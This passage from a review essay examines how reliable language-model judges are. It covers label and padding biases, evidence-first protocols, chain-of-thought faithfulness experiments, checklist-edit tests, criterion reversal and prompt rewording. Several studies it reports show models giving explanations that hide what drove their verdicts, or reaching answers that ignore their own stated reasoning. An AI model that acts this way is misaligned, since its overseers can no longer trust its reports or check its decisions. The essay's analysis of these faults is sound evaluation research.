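A judge comparing two texts can also pick up cues about who wrote them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers to a factual question or between two short stories. They added a label to each text, such as a date or the author's education, then swapped the labels. The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first text when the labels were swapped. A positive shift means the judge favoured the label named first.

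| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or White author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

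Some of this behaviour is defensible, since a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. That reason doesn't apply to stories, where the shifts were larger on average (23 points, compared with 18) and the explanations mentioned the labels less often (2%, compared with 10%). Nor should a mention be treated as proof of influence. In the last row, Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the labels barely changed its overall choices.

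The prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the explanations could not influence the choice. The experiment therefore tests justifications written after a direct answer rather than chain-of-thought.

Reasoning before the verdict may help a judge resist such cues. Jayarao and colleagues told their 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. Its verdicts were 86.6% consistent with thinking off and 91.8% consistent with thinking on. When they padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it. They did not run these tests with their rubrics.

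### Direct verdicts, named criteria and evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared language-model judges with and without criteria. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so the right verdict was usually a tie. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

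The judges followed three protocols:

- **Direct verdict:** decide which summary is better overall and briefly explain why.
- **Named criteria:** do the same, but evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** write notes on each of the four criteria, with quotations and no verdict. Then score both summaries using only those notes, and add up the scores.

Tapwal and colleagues labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. They also swapped these labels, or replaced them with a placebo, a credible-looking badge that carried no information. A language model had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels were wrong for one of them. The table shows how many times Gemma preferred candidate 1, preferred candidate 2, or called a tie. The display order was random, so candidate 1 did not always appear first.

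| Labels | Direct verdict | Named criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| True | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flipped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Without labels, naming the criteria helped the judges identify equal summaries. Across the five models, they chose a tie 71% to 84% of the time with named criteria, 82% to 94% with evidence first, and never with the direct prompt, even though that prompt listed a tie as an option.

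Adding labels removed most of the ties from the named-criteria condition, but the judges don't seem to have based their verdicts on the labels' content. Gemma preferred candidate 1 about equally often with true and flipped labels (680 and 683 times), and the other four judges showed the same pattern. A judge that favoured whichever summary had the "language model" label would have switched to candidate 2 when the labels were flipped. The presence of labels pushed the verdicts towards candidate 1, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

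The main measure of label influence hides this. Tapwal and colleagues calculate the share of all movement that goes in the direction of the label:

share = towards the label / (towards the label + against the label + into ties)

Fairly similar shares can come from rises of very different sizes. For Qwen with true labels, the share was 1.00 with named criteria, from a rise of 699 verdicts in 1,000, and 0.77 with evidence first, from a rise of 10. With flipped labels, Mistral's direct verdicts for candidate 1 rose from 550 to 1,000, but the share was zero because the whole rise went against the label.

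The paper also gives a share of about 1.00 for Qwen with named criteria and flipped labels, which would mean Qwen followed the false labels. The printed verdicts contradict this, since Qwen preferred candidate 1 by 861 to 42. The share is based on a shift of 0.666, which matches the verdicts with placebo labels, so the paper may have mixed up the two conditions.

### Testing the benefit of recording evidence

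In the most striking result, judges decided with flipped labels, learned the true ones and then decided again. They changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts and 76% to 82% of their verdicts with named criteria, but only 5% to 22% of their evidence-first verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear what the gap means, because the evidence-first judges called 82% to 92% of the pairs ties when the labels were flipped, and learning who wrote the summaries gives a judge little reason to revise a tie. A judge that called every pair a tie would look perfect on this test because it would never revise anything. Tapwal and colleagues also compared language-model summaries with clearly worse ones from older software, but they did not break down those results by protocol, so it is unknown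 whether the evidence-first judges would still notice a real difference in quality.

Ties don't fully explain the result, however. Gemma revised 22% of its evidence-first verdicts, but only 7.7% of its verdicts under flipped labels had been preferences. So at least 14% of the pairs must have gone from a tie to a preference, despite the instruction to use only the recorded notes.

The high revision rates for the other protocols also need a control. Mistral's direct verdict favoured candidate 1 in all 1,000 pairs with flipped labels and in all 1,000 with true labels. If revealing the true labels later had the same effect as showing them from the start, Mistral would have kept all its verdicts, but it revised 76% of them. The correction, or simply the second request, may have acted as a cue that the first verdict was wrong. Asking the judges to decide again without new information would have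 measured the effect of the second request.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar protocol on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using 1,500 pairs for which people had a clear preference, so a tie was always wrong. In one version, the judge listed criteria and quoted evidence in the same call as its verdict. In the "evidence lock" version, one call wrote the evidence and a second reached a verdict from that record alone, without seeing the answers.

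| Protocol | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with reasons | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Criteria and evidence in the same call | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Compared with listing evidence in the same call, the lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). It also made the judges more sensitive to an irrelevant cue, the order of the answers. Swapping the order changed the verdict more often with the lock than without it, by 8 to 10 percentage points.

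This probably happened because the notes left out details the second call needed. The evidence-first prompt that Tapwal and colleagues printed includes the document and both summaries, so their judges may have been able to look back at the texts. Singh recommends keeping the record for review while letting the judge see the original answers when it decides. Singh did not plant labels, so a lock might still protect against that cue, but the results show that it could also lower accuracy.

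Evidence requirements can still be part of a good grader. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed checklist, checked the judge's cited evidence against the text and adjusted the scores to match human graders. On a set of student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more. The method learned the adjustment from 200 human-graded examples, which the simpler graders in the main comparison did not have. Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment alone doesn't explain the gain.

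### Whether criteria amplify rationalisation

Tapwal and colleagues argue that criteria can worsen bias by giving the judge more ways to justify a biased verdict. For example, the judge could cite fluency to justify preferring a confident tone, or completeness to justify preferring padding. Their evidence comes from two tests in which they padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it to sound more confident.

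| Result | Direct verdict | Named criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations in line with the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Shift towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations in line with the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Judges given named criteria were the most susceptible to the cue. Tapwal and colleagues say these judges write notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt asks for neither, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. This is direct answering with four criteria in the prompt, so the experiment can't show that reasoning through the criteria made judges more susceptible.

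The order in which a model gives its reasons and its answer can matter a great deal. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave flawed dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. The order made little difference to fact-checking in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), where Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.5% of the time with the justification first and 69.7% with the verdict first. A reasons-first version of the named-criteria prompt might therefore have given a different result.

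The comparison with direct verdicts is also uneven. Without cues, the direct judges chose each summary about half the time, so a cue could raise either summary's share by at most about 50 points. Judges with named criteria mostly called ties, which left room for a shift of 80 to 90 points. If verdicts in the padding test started from similar rates, the direct judges shifted by 8% to 22% of the maximum possible, and the judges with named criteria by about 10% to 18%. On that measure, naming the criteria did not clearly make the judges more susceptible. The raw differences are also only a few points, so the missing confidence intervals matter much more here than they did for the revisions.

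The padding result still shows a weakness in short lists of criteria, because naming a criterion in the prompt was not enough to make these small models apply it. Conciseness was one of the four criteria and should have counted against the padded summary, but the judges moved towards it.

There is better evidence that a rubric or reference answer can expose a judge to new biases. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the weaker response in a pair to exploit the extra material given to the judge. A reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on the altered ones. They also found that judges with rubrics tended to overlook problems the rubric didn't mention and to give similar marks on separate criteria. Judges can misapply criteria in these ways whether or not they invent reasons afterwards.

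Singh's version with criteria and evidence in the same call is the closest test of amplification in recent models. Compared with an ordinary explanation, it changed sensitivity to answer order by −1.5 points for Claude (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +0.3) and −0.5 for GPT-5 (−1.9 to +1.1). These intervals suggest that criteria worsened the order effect only slightly, if at all, but Singh did not test padding or a confident tone, the cues behind the original claim.

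## Experiments that edit the reasoning or the criteria

A researcher can test whether the model adds up its marks by editing one of them. In the silicon example, the researcher changes B to false, leaves the student's answer as it is and asks for the total again. If the total drops from 5 to 3, the edited mark caused the drop, because the student's answer stayed the same. Without the edit, a total that matches the marks doesn't show that the model added them up, because the student's answer influences both the marks and the total.

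### Cutting and corrupting free-form reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests in two main ways. In one, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away. In the other, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and then asked for the answer.

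The table shows four of the tests. Sensitivity is 0 if the answer never changed, regardless of where the edit was, and 1 if it always changed.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
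| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its written reasoning in tasks where it did badly without that reasoning. It already knew the answers to the easy science questions, so the steps it wrote made almost no difference. LogiQA was an exception to this pattern, since the reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which is easier than editing the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that this measure tracked accuracy closely after correcting for weak models' tendency to pick the same letter whatever the question (R² = 0.74, which means that accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the variation). A model that can get the answer without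 reasoning will give it both times, whether or not it uses the reasoning when it has some, so the measure is a poor substitute for editing the reasoning.

### Separate sub-questions

A rubric breaks a decision into parts, and another experiment from 2023 suggests that this can make a model rely more on its written reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared free-form reasoning with two ways of splitting up a question. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model would write and answer a sub-question about when each band formed (1996 and 2004), then answer yes. One method did all of this in a single call, while the other answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

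The model shared its base with Claude 1.3, and the 1,200 questions came from four tests.

| Measure | Free-form reasoning | Sub-questions, one call | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cuts, from 0 to 100 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

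Separate calls made the answer depend more on the written steps by every measure, but they lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. That is most of the gain from reasoning, since the model scored 79.7% with worked examples and no reasoning. Splitting the question within one call barely reduced accuracy and tripled the effect of a mistake. But it hardly changed how sensitive the answer was to cuts to the reasoning, and it made the model easier to sway with a suggestion. Four tests on one model aren't enough to determine which of these measures matters most.

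Some of the difference between 9.6% and 28.7% may also reflect how easily the model could recover from a mistake. If someone changes 1996 to 2006, nothing else in the two sub-answers contradicts the new date, so the answer flips. Free-form reasoning tends to repeat itself, and the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so it had a chance to return to the right conclusion.

The method resembles judging each criterion in a separate call, but the model wrote its own sub-questions, and there was no rule for combining the answers. A researcher who edits one sub-answer therefore can't always tell what the final answer should be, as they could with an aggregation rule.

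### Edits with one right answer

In March 2026, Somov and colleagues published a test built around such rules. They chose four benchmarks on which a program can compute the decision from the intermediate steps:

- RiceChem: a true-or-false checklist gives the grade for a chemistry answer.
- AVeriTeC: yes-or-no answers to several questions give a verdict on a factual claim, supported or refuted.
- TabFact: a formal query on a table shows whether a statement about the table is true.
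- CRUXEval: a line-by-line record of a short Python program's variables gives the program's output.

They tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The procedure for RiceChem went as follows:

1. The model reads the student's answer, fills in the checklist and gives a grade.
2. The researchers compare the checklist with the correct one. If the model's list is right, they put an error into it. If it is wrong, they replace it with the correct list.
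3. The model sees the student's answer again, with the edited list at the start of its own reply, followed by the words "Final grade". It can add only the grade.
4. A program computes the grade that the edited list implies and compares it with the model's.

Somov and colleagues report two main measures. F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's first decision follows from its own list. F_Strong is the share in which that is true and the second decision also follows from the edited list. If an edit to the silicon list removes B's 2 points, three possible pairs of scores would count as follows:

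| Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Counts towards F_ID | Counts towards F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 3 | No | No |

The real RiceChem prompt gives one point for each true item, so flipping one item should change the grade by one point. In one case, Qwen 3 8B gave a student a 7, and when the researchers changed one item to false, it gave a 6. In another case, the model gave a 6. According to the paper, the model's checklist supported that grade, but the printed list has only four true items. When the researchers supplied the correct list, which has two true items, the model gave a 2. As in the last row of the table, the model followed the edited list but had not followed its own.

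The next table shows how often the grade or verdict followed from the list, in percent. The "before" columns give F_ID and the "both" columns give F_Strong.

| Model | RiceChem, before | RiceChem, after | RiceChem, both | AVeriTeC, before | AVeriTeC, after | AVeriTeC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 36 | 22 | 72 | 50 | 41 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 43 | 40 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92 | 74 | 68 | 84 | 78 | 65 |
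| Qwen 3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 | 81 | 74 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83 | 83 | 70 | 45 | 12 | 10 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points between F_ID and F_Strong on three of the four benchmarks. That range seems to exclude the largest Qwen model. With all 12 models included, the average gap is 18 points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC, 24 on CRUXEval and 7 on TabFact.

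The gap overstates the problem, however, because counting errors produce a gap even in a model that never ignores an edit. Qwen 3 32B followed its own RiceChem lists 85% of the time and the edited ones 86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have followed both lists in about 73% of cases, and it did so in 75%. Its 10-point gap is therefore no larger than counting errors alone would produce.

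Comparing "before" with "after" avoids this. Averaged over the 12 models, the share of decisions that followed from the list fell from 63% to 58% on RiceChem, from 70% to 55% on AVeriTeC, and from 46% to 30% on CRUXEval. On TabFact it rose from 29% to 48%, perhaps because the researchers' corrected queries were better formed than the models' own.

The AVeriTeC figure for the largest Qwen model probably doesn't measure reliance. When Somov and colleagues told the model more firmly to follow the checklist, its accuracy on this two-way choice dropped from 40% to 4% and then to zero. A model with bad judgement would still choose correctly some of the time, so it more likely answered in a form the scoring script couldn't read.

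### Poor arithmetic or a direct path to the answer

A model can fail this test because it can't apply the rule to the edited list, or because it bases its decision directly on the case instead of the list. To remove the first cause, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that computes the grade. Each model still filled in the checklist, but then passed the true and false values to the tool instead of writing a grade itself.

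The gap almost disappeared, falling below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma 2 2B (26 points) and Falcon 3 3B (18 points), which had trouble writing a correct call to the tool. The size of the drop on AVeriTeC is less clear because the reported starting gaps conflict. They are 63 points for Qwen 3 8B and 62 for Qwen 3 1.7B in the discussion of the tool, but 41 and 17 in the main results.

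Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational". But the tool also blocks the direct path, because a model that only copies out a list cannot give its own verdict. The result fits either cause, so only the differences between benchmarks can help tell them apart.

Arithmetic errors explain a lot of the results on RiceChem. Several small models couldn't reliably count the true items in their own lists, and most of the largest models counted as accurately after the edit as before. Qwen 3 4B, however, counted its own lists correctly 92% of the time and the edited ones only 74% of the time, although an edited list is no harder to count. This suggests that the student's answer had some influence on its count.

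CRUXEval gives the clearest sign of a direct path from input to answer. For example, if a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If the researchers change the 4 in the model's record to a 7, the output should become 14, but the model can still get 8 from the code. Larger Qwen models were better at following their own records but often worse at following edited ones. The 235-billion-parameter model followed its record in 74% of cases before the edit and 17% after it. A model that traces code this well can surely double a number, so it probably worked out the answer from the program instead of the edited record.

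AVeriTeC is an intermediate case. Its verdicts need no arithmetic, and models can often reach them without a checklist. The 11 models that Somov and colleagues tested both ways averaged 82% accuracy without one. The same models averaged only 27% on RiceChem, so they were much less able to do without the checklist there. But the AVeriTeC prompt also calls for a verdict "based on the filled checklist" without stating how to combine the answers, and a "yes" to one question may count against the claim while a "yes" to another supports it. The worked examples in the prompt may not make the rule clear. This ambiguity could also help explain why accuracy on AVeriTeC fell to 61% when these models had to fill in the checklist first.

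Removing the student's answer from the second prompt and letting the model do the sum itself would separate the two causes better, because any remaining errors would be arithmetic. Somov and colleagues don't report this version.

### Computing the verdict outside the model

A designer can fix the problem without knowing its cause. If the rule is a formula, ordinary software can apply it to the marks without the model having to call a tool. Rao and Callison-Burch built their toolkit this way, and checked its totals against hand-worked examples with unequal weights, penalties and criteria that the judge couldn't assess. When a teacher changes B to false in such a system, the grade always drops by 2.

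Even with the tool, a grade is only as accurate as the marks it is based on. Average accuracy on RiceChem was 29% with the tool and 28% without it, but accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 49% to 28% on TabFact. Failed tool calls may account for some of this drop. The tool also prevents a model that has written a faulty query from reaching the right verdict by looking directly at the table. This direct path weakens the link between criteria and decision, but it sometimes corrects the decision when the model has misjudged the criteria. An examiner who wants grades that students can check should probably block the path anyway and work on making the marks more accurate.

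Changing the formula that combines the marks is less likely to help. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a judge's marks fixed and had software combine them using different weights and a hierarchy of criteria. Neither change consistently improved results, even with the weighting method that Shen and colleagues had found useful. Sun and colleagues lost far more accuracy when they made their learned weights equal, so the formula's effect may depend on how the criteria were produced. In an exam or a benefits policy, the designer can't choose the formula anyway.

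Some decisions, such as a court's weighing of several factors, have no formula, so a program can't carry out the last step. The model itself has to decide based on its stated judgements, and Somov and colleagues tried two ways of making it do so.

One approach was to strengthen the prompt's instruction to follow the checklist. A stronger version told the model that someone might have altered the checklist and that the checklist takes priority over the case. The strongest called it "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On RiceChem, the strongest wording raised F_Strong from 52% to 63% for Qwen 3 8B but lowered it from 27% to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over all 12 models, F_Strong rose by about 3 points on RiceChem and 6 on AVeriTeC. On AVeriTeC, it rose by 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 19 for Qwen 3 14B and 26 for Qwen 3 32B, but fell by 10 for Qwen 3 8B. Stronger wording is easy to try, but it should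 be tested on the model in use because it doesn't help every model.

The other was *preference training*. The researchers showed a model pairs of responses to the same edited list, one that followed the list and one that kept the old verdict, and trained it to prefer the first. F_Strong for Qwen 3 8B on RiceChem rose from 52% to 73%, but accuracy stayed at 30%, so the model followed its marks more often but its marking did not improve. The same training barely helped Llama 3.1 8B on RiceChem (27% to 29%). On AVeriTeC, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92%, but F_Strong slipped from 31% to 29%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model was no better at following the edited list.

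### Whether a model should follow a false edit

In the silicon example, the student plainly wrote that the remaining electrons repel each other less. A model given both that sentence and a list marking B false has good evidence that the mark is wrong, and the standard prompt never mentions that the list might have been edited. Giving the answer a 5 anyway may therefore be reasonable.

If models resist edits because the edits are false, they should accept corrections more readily than errors. But when Somov and colleagues corrected a wrong list, most models followed the correction less often than they followed a newly introduced error. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

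That counts against the flattering explanation but doesn't rule it out. Corrections arise only where the model misread the case, so the corrected list also conflicts with the model's reading. These are also likely to be the harder cases, and a correction can change several items at once. The models may therefore be following their own reading of the case over the list, whichever is right. The gains that some larger models made on AVeriTeC, once the prompt specified which to rely on, fit that account. Under either explanation, a teacher who fixes a mark can still see the grade stay the same.

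A model that distrusts a step could also say so, but Somov and colleagues let it add only a grade. They had also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning on. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. The researchers placed each argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the inserted argument contradicted the model's original view.

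To count as faithful, a model had to pass two tests:

- Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the inserted argument. It could change course if it pointed out what was wrong.
- The inserted argument had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

The models passed both tests in 50.3% of cases. The figure was 70.2% for legal questions, 58.0% for deciding whether to accept a research paper and 28.1% for mathematics. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer fails the second test, so some of the failures are sensible refusals. But the most common failure was to drop the inserted argument, or the model's own new conclusion, without explaining why. The answer may well have been right in such cases, but a reader would find an argument for one verdict followed by a different verdict.

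A high score is also not always desirable, because the inserted arguments were wrong and a model could pass both tests by following one to a wrong answer. Legal questions often allow several defensible lines of argument, which may make it easier for a model to continue a bad one. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task.

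The way a model learned to reason seemed to affect its faithfulness. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward for correct answers, lowered the share of faithful cases from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Model size did not predict faithfulness well. Qwen 3 32B reached 73.3%, while the larger gpt-oss-120b reached 27.5%. Commercial models often have safeguards that make it hard for outsiders to edit their reasoning, so Han and colleagues' main results cover only open models.

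### Reversing the answer

If software computes the total, researchers still have to test whether each mark depends on the answer and the criterion. They can do that by changing one and keeping the other the same.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) did both, using conversations and criteria from HealthBench. For the test of answers, the small model Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each response separately.

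| Verdicts on the two responses | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Satisfying response met the criterion, violating one did not | 37.7% |
| Both met it | 21.7% |
| Neither met it | 22.7% |
| Violating response met it, satisfying one did not | 17.8% |

The judge reversed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. It passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, which is a weak separation for a grader.

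It is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the judge. The verdicts were reversed in 17.8% of pairs, which merely ignoring the answer would not explain. Random variation could, because the listed settings sample the models' outputs with considerable randomness. Bad test material could also be the cause. A model with 7 billion parameters may not write a medically sound answer when asked for one, and although Bagaria and colleagues reviewed the pairs by hand, they don't report how many were right. Judging the same response twice would have shown how often the verdict changes without an edit.

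A more careful experiment from the previous month suggests that the weakness isn't confined to one small judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to the claims, such as changing "The method may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins, or removing "may". One family of models wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then labelled each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to make a claim go too far. The judges, which came from neither model family, saw the claims only after these checks.

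The verdict changed in only 31.9% of the cases where it should have. It stayed the same in 94.5% of the cases where an edit made no difference to the claim, so random variation explains little of the result. Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two figures together because a judge that never changed its verdict would score 100% on the second.

The judges reacted to a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", 44.5% of the time, but to the removal of a hedge only 21.0% of the time. These edits are far subtler than a full reversal, and the researchers set the pass mark so that judges would rarely react to harmless edits, which also makes them less likely to react to meaningful ones. The 31.9% is therefore not a general failure rate, but it suggests that a judge can seem reliable on repeated and reworded cases and still miss a single word that should change the score.

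### Reversing the criterion

In their other test, Bagaria and colleagues left the response unchanged and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of 1,000 responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% of a similar number by a Llama model. At first glance, the criterion had little effect on the judge's verdicts.

The wording of the reversed criteria may explain some of these failures. For the Gemma responses, the judge gave "not met" for both the original and the reversed criterion 82.4% of the time, and "met" for both only 0.8% of the time. Two "not met" verdicts contradict each other only if the reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original. Suppose the original requires the answer to state the correct dose of a drug, and the reversed version requires it to state an incorrect dose. An answer that mentions no dose fails both, so "not met" is the correct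 verdict each time. Gemma's responses failed most of the original criteria, so this could have happened often. A person could have avoided this problem by wording the reversal as "does not state the correct dose".

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge may be neglecting the responses, but a careful judge could also produce this result because some criteria are hard to meet. If hardly any answer mentions a rare drug interaction, a classifier can learn to predict failure from the words "drug interaction", and a judge that reads every answer carefully will usually reach the same verdict.

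Stronger judges can change their verdicts sharply when the criteria change. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, correct and flawed reports to pass or fail. The judges passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports when given six handwritten checks, but only 0% to 4.2% when given twelve checks written by a model. The handwritten checks gave almost the same result whether they were written as a checklist, a paragraph or a set of five-point scales.

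Without criteria, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. The handwritten checks caught every flaw. The model-written checks did too, but they rejected nearly every report, so that result means little. The experiment shows that the criteria largely decided these verdicts. It didn't reverse any single criterion, so it can't show whether each one had the effect its author intended.

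Recent judges sometimes replace a criterion with one of their own. In one error that Peng and colleagues describe, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English, although the criterion required the assistant's visible output to be in Chinese. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that correctly described a filter for copied code because the answer hadn't called the filter a necessary precaution, which the criterion didn't ask for. Code that adds up the marks would include both errors in the total.

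## Tests that reword the instructions or the case

A verdict should change when a researcher reverses a criterion, but not when they only reword it. Researchers can test paraphrase stability by rewording any of three texts, so two studies that both report on "paraphrase" may not have reworded the same one. The following examples are from the silicon question.

| Text | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
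| Instructions | Give a score from 0 to 8. | Rate this answer on a scale of 0 to 8. |
| Rubric, criterion B | Each removal leaves less repulsion among the remaining electrons. | The electrons that stay repel each other less after each removal. |
| Student's answer | "The others repel each other less." | "The electrons left behind push each other apart less strongly." |

The score should be 5 every time. If rewording the instructions changes it, two teachers with the same rubric will give different grades. Two students who know the same chemistry will also get different grades if the score depends on how they phrase their answers.

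### Five wordings of the same instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions for 33 combinations of dataset and judging task. For each, they took an existing prompt, had Claude 3 Opus write four more versions, and gave all five to five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, for a total of 825 conditions. One rewrite replaced the question of whether a response is understandable with whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

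Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. When the models judged 100 cases five times with a fixed prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40. They also write that it fell to 0.24, but they don't show how they calculated this. The 0.40 is the safer figure because readers can recompute it from the results by task and model. Those results leave out three summarization tasks, but even zero agreement on all three would lower the average only to 0.29.

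Rewording the instructions affected people much less than it affected the models. Ten freelance annotators who worked from reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. In two earlier annotation studies that Subasic and colleagues cite, rewording the guidelines lowered people's agreement by 0.09 and 0.11. The models' agreement fell by about 0.5, roughly five times as much.

The fall in kappa can make it seem that more verdicts changed than actually did. On yes-or-no questions about dialogue, the verdict with the original wording matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases, although kappa was only 0.26 to 0.39. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every response gets the same verdict. Suppose 95 of 100 responses pass under each of two wordings, and the two verdicts agree on 94 responses. Agreement on 90.5 would be expected by chance, so kappa is (94 − 90.5) / (100 −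 90.5), or about 0.37.

The instability was clearer on tasks with a longer scale, where the score with the original wording matched the majority score in only 44% of cases, and no score had a majority in 41%. Fleiss' kappa also overstates the disagreement here, since it counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement.

### Rewording compared with asking again

Subasic and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, almost to zero. When they raised it to 0.7, a fairly ordinary setting, repeated runs of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of only 0.39. Rerunning the judge at that setting reduces agreement about as much as rewording the prompt does at a temperature near zero. Researchers who ignore this when testing rewordings would attribute random variation to the wording.

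Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, subtract each judge's randomness from the measured effect of rewording. They gave 880 items to 25 judges, using each of two wordings twice. If a judge repeats its verdict 96% of the time with identical wording and 90% of the time across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 6 percentage points. The subtraction is unreliable for very inconsistent judges, because rewording can't lower their already low agreement much. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that repeat their verdicts less than 90% of the time with identical wording.

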